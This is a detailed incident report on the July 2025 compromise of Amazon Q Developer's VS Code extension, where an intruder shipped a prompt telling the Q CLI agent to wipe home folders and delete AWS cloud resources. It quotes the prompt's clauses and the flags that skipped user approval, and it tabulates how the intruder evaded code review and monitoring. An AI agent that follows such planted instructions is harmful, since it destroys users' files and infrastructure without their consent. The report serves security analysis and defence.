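# The data-wiping prompt shipped in Amazon Q Developer's VS Code extension, July 2025

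## What was planted in Amazon Q Developer in July 2025?

On 17 July 2025 Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, released version 1.84.0 of Amazon Q Developer for Visual Studio Code, an AI assistant for programmers. The release contained code that an outsider had planted in the project four days earlier. On a user's machine, the code tried to start another Amazon product, an AI agent for the terminal, with a prompt to delete the user's files and cloud resources. AWS reported in its *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) that a syntax error stopped the code. AWS released a clean version, 1.85.0, on 19 July.

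404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* first made the matter public on 23 July. The destructive part of the planted code was a paragraph of English that gave a goal and a few examples and relied on Amazon's agent to work out the rest. A conventional wiper, a program written to destroy data, contains the deletion commands themselves.

### The extension and the command-line agent

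Visual Studio Code is Microsoft's code editor. Programmers add features to it by installing extensions from an online marketplace, and the editor normally updates them in the background. Amazon's extension suggests code as the programmer types and answers questions in a chat panel. SC Media, a cybersecurity news outlet, reported that it had been installed more than 964,000 times. That figure counts all installations since the extension first appeared in the marketplace, so it does not measure how many people received version 1.84.0.

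During 2025 AWS turned its assistant into a coding agent, an AI system that can run commands, edit files and call outside services as well as suggest code. A language model reads the user's request and picks a tool, the surrounding software runs it, and the output goes back to the model. These steps repeat until the model determines that the task is finished. AWS announced the terminal version first, on 6 March, in *Amazon Q Developer announces a new CLI agent within the command line* (2025). (A CLI, or command-line interface, is a program that people operate by typing.) AWS later announced in *Intelligent coding at your fingertips* that the extension could also read and write files and run shell commands.

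*CVE-2025-8217 Detail*, the entry for this incident in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes the planted code as designed to call the Q command-line tool whenever the extension launched in VS Code. The security company JFrog gave the same description in *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025). A likely reason for using the command-line tool is that any program can start it with a single line of text.

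Relying on the Q command-line tool also narrowed the attack, because the tool is a separate program that a developer has to install and log in to. If a developer had only the extension, the planted code had no agent to start. The July 2025 edition of AWS's *Amazon Q Developer User Guide* lists macOS and certain versions of Linux as the supported systems and refers Windows users to an outside blog post for a workaround.

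AWS's *Built-in Tools* lists what the tool could use where it was present. One built-in tool reads files, and another creates and edits them. `execute_bash` runs any command in the shell (the program that carries out typed instructions to the operating system), and `use_aws` sends requests to Amazon's cloud. A shell command runs with the rights of the logged-in user, so it can delete whatever that user can delete.

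The cloud side depends on login credentials, which developers who work with AWS usually keep on their own machines so that they don't have to sign in for every command. The credentials are stored in named sets called profiles. Any program running under the developer's user account can use those profiles to act in the cloud as the developer. The possible damage depends on each profile's permissions, which might cover a single test server or everything a company runs.

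By default, the agent could read files freely but had to ask before using its other tools. The user could approve the action once, refuse it, or trust the tool for the rest of the session. These permissions varied between versions. A post on AWS's developer blog showed a permissions screen where read-only shell and cloud commands also ran without approval. Under both sets of permissions, deleting something required the user's approval.

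### From repository to release

AWS develops the extension publicly in aws-toolkit-vscode, a repository on the code-hosting site GitHub. A repository stores a project's code and its full history. Each recorded change is a commit, which carries an author's name, a time and a short message. Outsiders normally cannot commit to a repository directly, so they submit a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers can review and accept or reject.

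AWS uses its own service, CodeBuild, to build the extension and run its tests automatically, including on code that arrives in pull requests. Services like this often need an access token to read from the repository or write to it. The token is a secret string that lets anyone who holds it act on the repository with set permissions. GitHub checks the token but not whether its rightful owner is using it.

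According to AWS, the intruder, an unidentified person behind the GitHub account lkmanka58, obtained an overly permissive token from the CodeBuild configuration and used it to commit the code directly. Many early accounts differ. The security company Koi, for example, described a routine-looking pull request that Amazon's reviewers let through. AWS's account and the public commit history both point to the stolen token.

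The case counts as a supply-chain attack because the code reached users inside an official release. Such an attack reaches people by tampering with how software they already trust is made or delivered.

### The wiping prompt, clause by clause

A prompt is the text a person gives a language model to tell it what to do. The planted prompt has four sentences and a little over a hundred words. Koi published it in full with the surrounding code.

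The prompt opens by describing the model as "an AI agent with access to filesystem tools and bash". Instructions to a model often begin this way, and the description matches the access that the Q command-line tool had.

The next part of the prompt is the goal, to "clean a system to a near-factory state". A computer in its factory state is as the manufacturer shipped it, with none of the owner's files or programs. "Clean" suggests routine maintenance, and the intruder may have hoped that a model would be less likely to refuse maintenance than sabotage. If so, the wording hid little, because the same sentence also includes an instruction to delete "file-system and cloud resources".

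The agent was to start in the user's home directory, which holds documents, downloads and usually the developer's projects, and to ignore hidden directories. On macOS and Linux, these are the folders whose names begin with a dot. Programs keep their settings in them, and `.aws` holds the AWS profiles. Skipping these folders fits badly with the goal of a near-factory state, since many of the user's settings would survive, but it would have left the cloud credentials intact for a later step. The prompt contains no reason for skipping them, and the intruder may have just wanted to keep the machine working long enough to finish.

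The fourth sentence contains the rest of the instructions. The agent should "run continuously until the task is complete" and save a record of its deletions to `/tmp/CLEANER.LOG`, a file in the folder for temporary data. Such a log helps an agent keep its place in a long job, and a victim or investigator could also have used it to see what had been deleted. The agent should then clear "user-specified configuration files and directories", which is hard to interpret because no user would have been there to specify any.

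After the local files comes the cloud. The prompt directs the agent to find the AWS profiles on the machine, use them to list what each account contains, and delete it. It offers three commands as examples:

- `ec2 terminate-instances` shuts down virtual machines for good. EC2 is Amazon's service for renting servers, and a terminated server cannot be started again.
- `s3 rm` deletes stored objects. S3 is Amazon's storage service, where companies keep anything from website images to backups.
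- `iam delete-user` removes user accounts. IAM is the system that decides who may do what in an AWS account, so colleagues could have lost their access at the moment they needed it for repairs.

The three commands follow the words "such as", so the agent was not limited to them. They are also incomplete. Each has a blank for the profile name, and none names a particular server, file or user, so the agent would have had to look those up. The prompt ends with instructions to consult Amazon's documentation as necessary and "handle errors and exceptions properly".

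Koi said this set the prompt apart from ordinary malware, because a conventional malicious extension can do only what its author wrote into it, while an agent can adapt to whatever it finds on the machine. That distinction is sound, and the instruction about errors is a good example, since a fixed script tends to stop when it meets an unexpected refusal. But Koi, which sells protection against such extensions, overstated the contents when it wrote that the assistant was programmed to run `rm -rf`, the usual command for deleting a folder and everything in it. The published prompt does not contain that command. It mentions "bash commands" and leaves the choice to the agent. Relying on an agent also meant that the attack needed a second program on the machine, a logged-in user and a model that would follow the prompt, none of which a plain deletion script would have required.

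### The two options that removed the human

The planted code passed the prompt to the agent in one command:

`q --trust-all-tools --no-interactive "<the prompt>"`

The letter `q` starts the Q command-line tool. The two options after it decide whether anyone gets asked.

AWS defines `--trust-all-tools` in its user guide as allowing the model "to use any tool to run commands without asking for confirmation". The flag removes the confirmation step that normally comes before a file change, a shell command or a cloud request.

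The other option, `--no-interactive`, makes the tool take its prompt from the command and print its response without opening a conversation. Used alone, it would have protected the user, because nobody is there to approve the agent's actions and, according to the guide, the session fails as soon as the agent needs approval unless `--trust-all-tools` is also present. The intruder needed both options so that the agent could run unattended inside another program and continue past the first deletion.

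Both options were intended, documented features that programmers use to run an agent in unattended scripts. The guide shows them together in a harmless example that asks for the current directory, and Kiro Community, a site with help pages for the tool, gives the same pair in answer to a question about running it non-interactively. Users could also choose a narrower setting, `--trust-tools`, to name the tools they trusted and leave the rest subject to approval. In *Update script for latest q cli releases*, GitHub user jsamuel1 proposed this setting for an automated script, though the list of trusted tools included shell commands.

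AWS knew that trusting everything was risky, and the same guide advised against it in production environments or near sensitive data. The guide warned that a request to "clean up old files" might delete important configuration files, and that a request to "optimize my EC2 instances" might shut down running servers. Those examples were misunderstandings of well-meant requests, but the planted prompt asked for the same results on purpose. The person who chose the risky setting was also not the person who would bear the risk. The Q command-line tool is now the Kiro CLI, and Kiro's *CLI commands* still lists both options.

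### Short chronology

The times below are in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). The times of the commits, releases and news report come from Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection*, in which security researcher Michael Bargury pieced the events together from GitHub's public records.

| Time (UTC), July 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 July, 20:10 and 20:30 | The intruder commits the wiping prompt, then the code that pulls it into the release |
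| 17 July, 20:29 | AWS releases version 1.84.0 with the planted code |
| 19 July, 03:58 | AWS releases version 1.85.0 without it |
| 23 July, 14:02 | 404 Media breaks the story |
| 24 July, 01:00 | AWS publishes its first bulletin (6 p.m. on 23 July, Pacific time) |

Version 1.84.0 was the newest release for about thirty-one and a half hours, though copies already installed kept the planted code until they were updated. Koi's figure of "five whole days" counts from the day the code was planted, and for most of that time the code was in the repository but had not reached anyone through an official release.

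### What the intruder said, and what the account had posted

A person who claimed to be the intruder told 404 Media that they wanted to expose Amazon's AI "security theater", meaning protection that is mostly for show. They said they had deliberately made the wiper defective, as a warning and to see whether Amazon would publicly admit the lapse. They also said they could have used the same access to run real wiping commands or install a data-stealing program, but chose not to.

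All of these claims come from an anonymous person, who made them after the event and whom they flatter. Earlier posts from the account lkmanka58 give some sense of its owner's mood. At 07:52 on 13 July, about twelve hours before the prompt was added, the account opened a complaint in Amazon's repository with a title that called the product a donkey. The complaint was later deleted, but Zenity Labs recovered the text from an archive. In it, the user called Amazon Q "a deceptive, broken, and non-functional service", alleged that functions the assistant claimed to have do not exist and that their supposed output is only prewritten messages, and urged people to boycott the product. A second, more vulgar complaint followed. The commit that added the wiping prompt has the message "Shut it down".

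The complaint that Zenity Labs reprinted does not mention Amazon's security. It comes from an angry customer who thinks the product is a fake, so revenge is at least as plausible a motive as a public-spirited warning. The person could have had both motives, and may have started out angry and found the nobler reason later, or discovered during the day how weak the protection was.

The claim that the defect was deliberate is harder to judge. The prompt's wording does not suggest that it was meant to fail, since it names real commands and prepares the agent for errors. Any defect the intruder introduced on purpose would have to be in the surrounding program code, where AWS located the syntax error, but an error there would look the same whether it was deliberate or accidental.

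## How did an outsider's code get into an official release?

In July 2025 most people heard that an outsider had sent Amazon a malicious pull request and that Amazon had approved it. Corey Quinn, who writes the newsletter Last Week in AWS, published the best-known version of this account on the day the story broke: "A hacker submitted a PR. It got merged." (Merging a pull request, or PR, means accepting its changes into the project.) Quinn then ridiculed Amazon's code review. A week later, Advisor Perspectives' *Amazon’s AI Coding Revealed a Dirty Little Secret* (2025) still said Amazon had approved the request without spotting the commands.

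The evidence suggests that the code got in through a stolen token rather than an approved pull request. The attacker probably did submit a pull request, but only to steal the token, and the theft could work whether or not anyone at Amazon approved the request.

The intruder's own account was closer to this than the retellings were. 404 Media reported the intruder's claim that they submitted a pull request and then planted the code. Michael Bargury quotes a longer version on his personal site, mbgsec. In it, the intruder says they sent the pull request at the end of June from "a random account with no existing access", received "admin credentials on a silver platter", and inserted the code on 13 July. That version does not place the malicious code in the pull request. Other reports confused the sequence, and *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (SC Media,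 2025) dated the pull request to 13 July, the day of the commits.

### How a test run gave away the token

AWS (2025) explained the theft on 25 July in a bulletin titled *Memory Dump Issue in AWS CodeBuild*. The sequence of events began with CodeBuild's automatic tests of pull requests, which a July 2024 copy of AWS's contributor guide also describes. The tests show maintainers whether a change breaks anything before they read it, so the build can start before anyone has looked at the change.

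To test code, a build has to run it. Wiz, a cloud security company that started looking into CodeBuild because of this incident, says in *CodeBreach* that in most build systems, anyone who controls the source code can make the build run whatever they like. So an outsider could run their own program inside AWS's build environment just by opening a pull request.

The same environment held the repository's access token. Wiz explained that CodeBuild's GitHub credentials are in the build environment's memory by default. The researchers who reported the problem to AWS demonstrated that code from a pull request could copy that memory and extract the token.

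The extension's token could write to the repository as well as read it. A read-only token would have been of little use to the outsider, since anyone can read a public repository. AWS called the token "inappropriately scoped", meaning that it had the wrong permissions for its job, and in its CodeBuild bulletin it advises customers to revoke write permissions unless they are absolutely necessary.

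An attacker could already have stolen the token by the time a maintainer opened the pull request, and rejecting the request would not have undone the theft. Most of the mockery of Amazon's reviewers was therefore misdirected. The mistake came earlier, when someone configured the project to run strangers' code with access to a powerful token.

GitHub also lets a project refuse any commit to its main branch (the current official copy of the code) that has not come through an approved pull request, which might have stopped the intruder. AWS has not said what rules of this kind the repository had, but it wrote in its bulletin that the weakness permits unapproved changes "absent sufficient repository controls and credential scoping", and the intruder's commits went through. AWS's release process then included the code automatically.

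### Who found the weakness, and when

AWS credits researchers from the Institute of Information Engineering at the Chinese Academy of Sciences with reporting the CodeBuild problem privately so that AWS could address it before the details became public. While investigating, AWS found that someone had already used the technique to take the access token for two of its own repositories. These were the AWS Toolkit for Visual Studio Code, which also contains Amazon Q, and the AWS SDK for .NET, a library that programs on Microsoft's .NET platform use to call Amazon's cloud. AWS's bulletins describe planted code only in the Amazon Q extension.

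An AWS spokesperson had already hinted at this history by saying that the company had stopped an attempt to exploit "a known issue in two open source repositories" (reprinted in AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q*, 2025). Quinn took "known" to mean that AWS had known about the problem and failed to fix it in time.

That may be right, but it can't be settled because AWS has not published the date it received the researchers' report. AWS says it discovered the badly scoped token while investigating the CodeBuild weakness, then replaced the credentials, removed the malicious code and released version 1.85.0. If events happened in that order, AWS was already investigating the weakness by 19 July, when it released the clean version. Whether it knew before 13 July, when a fix could have kept the code out, depends on when the report arrived.

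The general danger was already known. In January 2023, the security company Halborn told AWS about a different exposure of CodeBuild tokens and warned that an attacker might use such a token to write malicious code into a company's products. Wiz's *AWS CodeBuild vulnerability allows build process secrets extraction* notes that attackers had also used a similar memory technique in a supply-chain attack involving tj-actions/changed-files, an add-on for GitHub's build service.

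The catalogue number CVE-2025-8217 identifies the planted script, although The Stack, a technology news site, used it for the CodeBuild weakness. The official record, which GCVE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025) reproduces, has a title that begins "Inert Malicious script injected into Amazon Q Developer". A company that had removed version 1.84.0 of the extension could still have a CodeBuild project with the same weakness.

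### What the public record shows for 13 July

Bargury worked from GH Archive, a public store of GitHub activity, without access to AWS's internal logs. The archive's entries include each commit's identifier, and GitHub keeps a commit available under its identifier even after someone deletes the branch or tag (a label on one commit, usually marking a release) that led to it. Bargury could therefore read commits that no longer appeared in the project's visible history.

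At 19:26 UTC on Sunday 13 July, a commit under another contributor's name added a file called `extensionNode.bk` to the build scripts folder. The commit message described the file as a stable backup, and Bargury found nothing harmful in it. At 19:41, an account named aws-toolkit-automation created a tag called `stability`. The name suggests that software uses the account for routine jobs, but Bargury thought the archived event looked like an automated job that a person had started by hand.

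Next, at 20:10, the intruder's account, lkmanka58, changed the backup file in commit 1294b38. One line in the file, apparently left over from debugging, ran a harmless command to show the current folder. The intruder replaced that command with the call to the Q command-line tool and the wiping prompt. At 20:30 the same account added the downloader to the packaging script on the main branch in commit 678851b. The whole sequence, from the backup file to the downloader, took sixty-four minutes.

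Bargury's reconstruction for Zenity Labs contains no pull request for either of the intruder's commits. Pull request 7710 removed the downloader at 23:21 UTC on 18 July, about twenty-seven hours after the release. It had three reviewers, which Bargury found was more than usual compared with the requests before and after it.

The `stability` tag was created about half an hour before the prompt, so someone must have pointed it at the altered file later for the release to fetch the prompt from there. Bargury noticed that the archived event gives no commit for the tag and wondered whether the tag had been empty or someone had forcibly overwritten it. A person with write access could have done either.

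The other contributor's role is also unclear. Bargury asked whether this person was a harmless bystander whose work the intruder used as cover, or whether the intruder had taken over the account, but he did not reach a conclusion. A name on a commit is weak evidence because Git, the software that records the changes, accepts whatever author name and date the person making the commit supplies.

### How the downloader worked and what it avoided

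A packaging script turns source code into the file that users install. Koi published a function, `preparePackager`, that the intruder added to this script as part of a 67-line change. The function first checked where the script was running, and stopped unless the folder's path included "amazonq". The path mattered because the repository also produces the AWS Toolkit extension. The function then stopped unless a setting named `STAGE` had the value `prod`, which marks a production build, the kind AWS makes for release.

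When both conditions held, the function downloaded `extensionNode.bk` from the `stability` tag and saved it in the source folder as `extensionNode.ts`, the name of one of the extension's own files. The rest of the packaging process then used the altered copy as if it were the original. Koi wrote that the download came from a repository the attacker controlled, but the code Koi published contains the address of AWS's own repository.

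This arrangement kept the wiping prompt off the main branch. Someone reading the official source code could find the downloader, but to find the prompt they would have had to follow the address to the tag or open the finished package. Bargury told The Stack about several of the intruder's precautions. The table lists these and others, with the check each one avoided or weakened.

| What the intruder did | The check this got around |
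|---|---|
| Committed directly with the stolen token | A maintainer's review of a pull request |
| Put the prompt and the downloader in separate commits | Inspection of a single commit, which would show only half of the attack |
| Kept the prompt off the main branch | People or scanning tools that examine only the main branch |
| Limited the downloader to production builds | Automated tests and developers' trial builds |
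| Limited the downloader to Amazon Q | Builds of the AWS Toolkit, where a misplaced file might have caused errors |
| Fetched the file from AWS's own repository | Any filter or reader looking for downloads from unfamiliar addresses |
| Created the tag through an automation account | Anyone watching for unusual activity by people |
| Reused a harmless commit's message and author date | Anyone skimming the list of recent changes |
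| Worked on a Sunday | Colleagues who might notice a new commit during the working week |

The copied message came from a real fix by the contributor whose name was on the backup file. It concerned how the extension handles edits that a programmer accepts, a subject unlikely to attract attention. Bargury found that the two commits had the same message and author date but changed different files.

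He called the attacker sophisticated, which seems fair for the downloader, since its author had to understand AWS's build scripts well enough to add a step that ran only at release. But the downloader was poorly disguised. Its commit message mentioned accepted edits, although the commit changed the packaging script, and anyone who opened it would have seen a build step that downloads a source file. The commit with the prompt wasn't disguised at all. It carried the hostile message "Shut it down" and the name of the account behind that morning's complaint. The attacker's precautions were enough to get past a quick glance, and nobody looked more closely for four days.

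The production-only condition may have helped users. If the automated tests never ran the doctored file, they could not have revealed the syntax error that, by AWS's account, later stopped it. An intruder who wanted the code to work would then not have learned of the error from those tests.

### The missing pull request

Koi's account, in which someone approved a pull request, is the main alternative to AWS's. Koi wrote that AWS later removed the request from the repository. Koi regretted the removal because the discussion might have shown who approved the change and whether anyone had objected. It suggested that a reviewer may have been deceived, a reviewer's account may have been hijacked, or an insider may have been responsible.

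Koi gives no number for this pull request, no reviewer and no copy of the text. It may have assumed that a commit on the main branch must have come through a pull request, as outsiders' changes normally do, and treated the request's absence as proof of deletion. Deletion is plausible, because other traces of the intruder did disappear from GitHub. But Koi also says in its timeline that lkmanka58 merged the request. Merging requires write access, which an outsider does not have, and the stolen token would explain how the account obtained it.

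AWS had reasons to present itself well, but it admitted to a badly configured token and to a weakness in CodeBuild, a product it sells, in every region where the service runs. Admitting to a single careless reviewer would have been less damaging. Wiz, which studied CodeBuild independently, also concluded that the intruder used a pull request to compromise a build and then put code into the main branch. Later writing mostly accepts this version. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), for example, attributes the commit to a badly scoped token, though it adds no evidence of its own.

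Nobody outside AWS has yet identified the pull request used to steal the token, which is the first step in the company's account. "We still haven't seen the commit that actually got that token out", Bargury told The Stack. He searched GH Archive for activity by lkmanka58 in the repository during June and found none. In a follow-up on mbgsec, he added that he had found no deleted pull requests from that month either.

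These searches do not rule out the intruder's claim about late June. The intruder spoke of "a random account", which could have been a different one. The Stack described how an attacker can add a harmful commit to an innocent-looking pull request and remove the commit once the build has run, so the request might still be in the repository, looking harmless. The theft may also have happened in July, and the intruder got the date wrong or made it up.

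The account's other activity only slightly helps explain how the code got in. On 13 June, a month before the attack, lkmanka58 created a repository named `code_whisperer`, after the earlier name of Amazon's coding assistant. Bargury looked at it shortly before the repository and the account disappeared, and saw experiments with an automated login to an AWS account. The experiments suggest an early interest in how Amazon's tools sign in to the cloud, but they do not show a break-in. On 21 July, two days before the story broke, lkmanka58 posted a complaint in Turkish on GitHub's community forum about "invisible errors" in remote repositories. lkmanka58 admitted to having no evidence and promised to supply some soon.

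The intruder's word is the only evidence for the "silver platter." The phrase suggests that Amazon handed over the credentials, whereas AWS describes someone extracting a token from a build. Both descriptions could refer to the same event, since an intruder might well see a build that exposes a powerful token to any stranger as a gift. The claim of "admin" access is harder to check. AWS has confirmed that the token could write to the repository, but it has not published the token's full permissions or the date of the theft. Bargury has asked for both.

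## Did the prompt harm anyone, and did AWS tell customers enough?

The planted code almost certainly deleted nothing, but AWS didn't tell customers about it until nearly five days after releasing the fix, and its first notice understated what had happened. Published accounts of the harm seem to conflict, mostly because they use "execute" for different events. Assessing the harm means establishing separately whether the code reached users, whether it started, whether it got through to the agent, and whether the agent deleted anything.

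### How far the code got

Nobody disputes that the code reached users. AWS wrote in the final version of its bulletin that the code "was distributed with the extension", and Zenity Labs found the intruder's commit by comparing version 1.84.0 with the previous one.

The code also ran whenever a user launched the extension, according to the CVE record that GCVE reproduces. Wiz wrote that it "did execute on end users' machines", and The Stack reported that it ran on customers' "endpoints", meaning laptops and other user devices.

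The planted code ran, but according to the CVE record, a syntax error kept it from successfully calling the Q command-line tool. Wiz's statement is therefore consistent with AWS's description of the code as "unsuccessful in executing". Wiz meant the planted code itself, while AWS meant the whole attack, which stopped before any agent received the wiping prompt.

Without an agent, nothing could carry out the deletions. None of the coverage names a customer who lost a file or a server.

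Some summaries give the wrong reason for this outcome. An AI-generated entry in the incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, attributes it to unnamed "safeguards" (OECD's *Hacker Injects Destructive Commands into Amazon Q AI Coding Assistant* (2025)). AWS has described only a mistake in the code, not a safeguard that stopped it. AWSInsider and Johnivan's *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* (2025) blamed the prompt's formatting, but a language model can usually follow badly formatted English, so the formatting would have been poor protection.

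### The unexplained syntax error

No public account identifies the exact error. AWS has not published the faulty line, and Wiz called the error a typo without giving details.

The CVE record narrows the possibilities. In JavaScript, which VS Code extensions run on, a syntax error (a breach of the language's grammar) normally stops the whole file from loading. The planted code would then never have started, and the extension would probably have broken visibly. Since the code did start, the mistake was more likely in the text of the command it passed to the operating system, which JavaScript doesn't check.

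The planted command lacked the word `chat`, which fits this explanation. Kiro Community gives the unattended form of the command as `q chat --no-interactive --trust-all-tools`. If the tool's July 2025 version required `chat` before those options, it would have rejected the planted command. That is a guess, and nobody appears to have published a test of it.

In the timeline on mbgsec, the planted command lacks the quotation marks that JavaScript needs around it. The harmless command that it replaced lacks them too, so the marks probably disappeared when Bargury put the code on a web page. Their absence is therefore probably not evidence that the original code was broken.

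An outside researcher may still be able to settle the question by examining the compromised release. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm and near-harm involving AI, links to a copy on the software site SourceForge.

### How many people were exposed

AWS has not said how many people received version 1.84.0. The number most often cited, about 964,000, is the marketplace's total installations, which includes people who had removed the extension or had not opened their editor that week. The title of Koi's *Amazon's AI assistant almost nuked a million developers' production environments* uses roughly that total as the number of people who narrowly escaped.

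Lower estimates are more believable but no better supported. BeyondMachines' *Amazon Q developer extension for VS Code compromised* attributes a figure of "tens of thousands" to unnamed security researchers, who based it on the extension's popularity and Amazon's marketing. CyberInsider gave no source for its claim that "thousands" had downloaded the release. It also wrote that the release was available for at least 48 hours, but the release times on GitHub show that it was the newest version for about 31.5 hours.

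That was still long enough for automatic updates to reach many people. But the attack also needed the Q command-line tool, which users installed separately. In *Unable to configure Amazon Q on Mac*, a question on AWS's support forum, a user describes downloading version 1.12.2 of the tool and struggling to install it. Windows users first had to install WSL, Microsoft's system for running Linux programs on Windows. The people who had both products and opened the editor while 1.84.0 was installed must be fewer than those who received the update, but AWS has published neither number.

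Copies already installed kept the planted code after AWS withdrew the release, so AWS told customers in its final bulletin to remove every installation of version 1.84.0, including modified copies. The bulletin also included the file's hash, a digital fingerprint that administrators can search for.

### What the severity scores measure

AWS itself rated the flaw's technical severity as medium in the CVE record. On the 0-to-10 scale of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), it gave the flaw 5.1 under version 4.0 and 4.0 under the older version 3.1.

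The scores are based on a few ratings. AWS rated the flaw as easy to exploit without special privileges or any action by the user, but only from the affected machine. It rated the flaw as having no effect on the secrecy of data or the availability of systems, and a low effect on integrity, which means limited unauthorised changes.

Those ratings describe the broken code that AWS shipped. A working wiper would have had a high impact on both integrity and availability. Changing only those two ratings gives a version 3.1 score of 7.7, which counts as high. Neither score reflects how many people received the code or how serious the lapse at AWS was.

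The same record includes a 30 July assessment by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, which entered "none" under exploitation. The entry is consistent with AWS's account, but CISA based it on the evidence it knew of, not on an inspection of users' computers.

### Could AWS know that nobody was harmed?

Before publishing any bulletin, AWS told reporters that it had "confirmed that no customer resources were impacted", but it did not explain how it had confirmed this.

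Corey Quinn criticized the statement the same day in Last Week in AWS. He pointed out that the wiping prompt told the agent to record its deletions in a file on the user's computer, and that nothing would have sent that file to Amazon. AWS could not search the temporary folders of every customer who had run 1.84.0. He concluded that AWS was assuming either that nobody had run the release or that the intruder had been bluffing.

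AWS later explained that a defect in the code prevented it from starting the agent on any computer. If so, AWS could rule out harm by studying one copy, without collecting data from customers. This reasoning is sound, but AWS had not yet published it when Quinn wrote. He did mention the intruder's claim that the wiper was deliberately broken, but he called the claim beside the point and the intruder an unreliable narrator.

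The conclusion that the prompt harmed no one depends on the error having stopped the command on every machine. Developers had different operating systems and different versions of the Q command-line tool, and a command that one version rejects may work in another. AWS presumably checked this, but it has not described its tests, and outsiders can't repeat them without knowing what the error was.

Quinn overlooked evidence that AWS could have gathered itself. The Q command-line tool sends its prompts to a model on Amazon's servers, so any wiping prompt it sent would have reached AWS. Deletions of cloud resources can also leave entries in CloudTrail, AWS's record of activity in customers' accounts. AWS has not said whether it searched either source. It did specify which logs it had audited in response to a separate CodeBuild flaw that Wiz reported in August 2025.

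Toulas (2025), in *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands*, wrote for the security news site BleepingComputer that "some have reported" that the prompt ran without doing harm. Three days later Johnivan, who cited BleepingComputer for other details, attributed a similar claim to "some users". Neither writer, nor The Stack, identified anyone who had seen it happen.

The reports may well be true, and they would not contradict AWS. Many companies run monitoring software that records each command a computer tries to start. If the extension passed a faulty command to the operating system, that software could have logged the whole wiping prompt even if no agent acted on it. An administrator who found that entry could fairly say the prompt had been triggered. To show AWS was wrong, someone would need a record of the agent answering the prompt, a `CLEANER.LOG` file, or an unexplained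 deletion.

The lack of reported losses is fairly good evidence that the prompt did no harm, although Quinn mocked AWS for reasoning this way. People notice when their home folder disappears or their company's servers shut down, and after 23 July anyone who had suffered such a loss would have known to suspect the extension. A few small or belated losses could have escaped attention, but many large ones would be hard to miss.

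### When AWS acted and when it told customers

Once AWS began containing the problem, it acted quickly, releasing version 1.85.0 about four and a half hours after removing the downloader on 18 July. AWS wrote that it had revoked and replaced the stolen credentials "immediately" after identifying the problem, but it has not said when it identified the problem, so nobody outside the company can check that claim.

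After the clean release, AWS said nothing publicly until 404 Media's story appeared on 23 July. Its first bulletin came about eleven hours later, four days and twenty-one hours after the release.

GitHub's records date the fix to 19 July, but several news reports got the date wrong, which hid this gap. Toulas wrote that researchers alerted Amazon on 23 July and that the company released 1.85.0 the next day, and TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked* gives the same sequence. That sequence makes it look as though AWS fixed the problem and warned its customers almost at once.

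The correct dates also undermine Quinn's accusation that AWS acted only because a reporter had asked questions. AWS removed the code more than four days before the story was published, and says it found the code while following up on a report from security researchers. Quinn was right that AWS did not catch the intruder's commits on its own.

Quinn's complaint about secrecy is better supported. He wrote that AWS had pulled 1.84.0 from the marketplace without a changelog note, a security advisory or a CVE number, and that customers had to learn of the danger from the press. Kevin McLaughlin made a similar criticism in The Information's *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool*, noting that a prompt advisory is standard practice in the software industry and would have let customers scan their computers straight away. A former AWS manager told him that the lack of communication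 was arguably a bigger misstep than the malicious code. AWS's spokespeople had not explained the delay on the record.

The weakness in CodeBuild also affected AWS's customers, and announcing it early might have led other attackers to it before AWS had protections ready. That is a possible defence for withholding details of the weakness, but AWS could have told people to stop using 1.84.0 without explaining how the intruder got in. It did so on 23 July, two days before it published anything about CodeBuild.

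The delay probably did customers little harm, because the code did not work. But customers were still entitled to judge for themselves whether it had failed, and with earlier notice, a company that kept detailed logs could have checked while the evidence was fresh.

### Three versions of the bulletin

AWS revised its account twice in about two days. A copy of the first wording is still on a note-sharing site, and the second wording is preserved in news reports.

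| Version | What AWS said had happened | What AWS said about the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July, 6 p.m. Pacific time | Researchers reported that someone had "attempted" an unapproved change | It "did not affect any production services or end-users" |
| By 25 July | Researchers reported a potential for unapproved changes, and AWS then found an actual commit | The code was "incorrectly formatted" and "could not successfully execute" |
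| 25 July, 6 p.m. Pacific time | An intruder used a badly scoped token to commit malicious code, which went into a release | The code reached users but failed because of a syntax error |

The AWS bulletin of 23 July was misleading, as its own contents showed. It described an attempt, but also listed an affected version and said AWS had removed the unapproved code. The change had succeeded, and AWS had shipped it to customers six days earlier. The claim about "end-users" was defensible only if it meant that nobody had lost anything. iTnews' *Code syntax error prevented hacked AWS AI dev extension from running* reported the reversal and said the code had reached users' systems automatically.

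AWS's first wording is hard to explain by ignorance. In the second version of the bulletin, AWS said it discovered the commit before releasing 1.85.0. If that order is right, AWS knew by 19 July that the change had been made, yet four days later it still called it an attempt. Whoever wrote the bulletin may not have had the investigators' findings, or may have chosen the mildest available word.

AWS's advice to customers was also inconsistent. In the press statement, the spokesperson described version 1.85 as "an added precaution", but SC Media reported from the first bulletin that customers had to update to resolve the issue. In the final bulletin, AWS went further and told customers to remove every copy of 1.84.0. Someone who read only the press statement could reasonably have left the planted code installed.

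### What AWS answered and what it left open

AWS answered much of what Quinn had asked in two bulletins dated 25 July, the revised one on the extension and a separate one about CodeBuild. They explained why AWS believed the code was harmless, how the intruder had obtained access and which two repositories the stolen token covered. They also gave the incident a CVE number, though the full record did not appear until 30 July. Neither bulletin explained the delay or estimated how many people had received the release.

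Bargury had read AWS's explanation and still wanted more. He gave The Stack five questions, which AWS has answered only in part:

1. When did the attacker take the tokens, and which pull requests did they use? AWS has named the repositories but has given no date and identified no pull request.
2. What did the token allow, and did it reach beyond aws-toolkit-vscode into AWS's other GitHub projects? AWS has confirmed that it could write to the extension's repository. It has not listed the token's other permissions.
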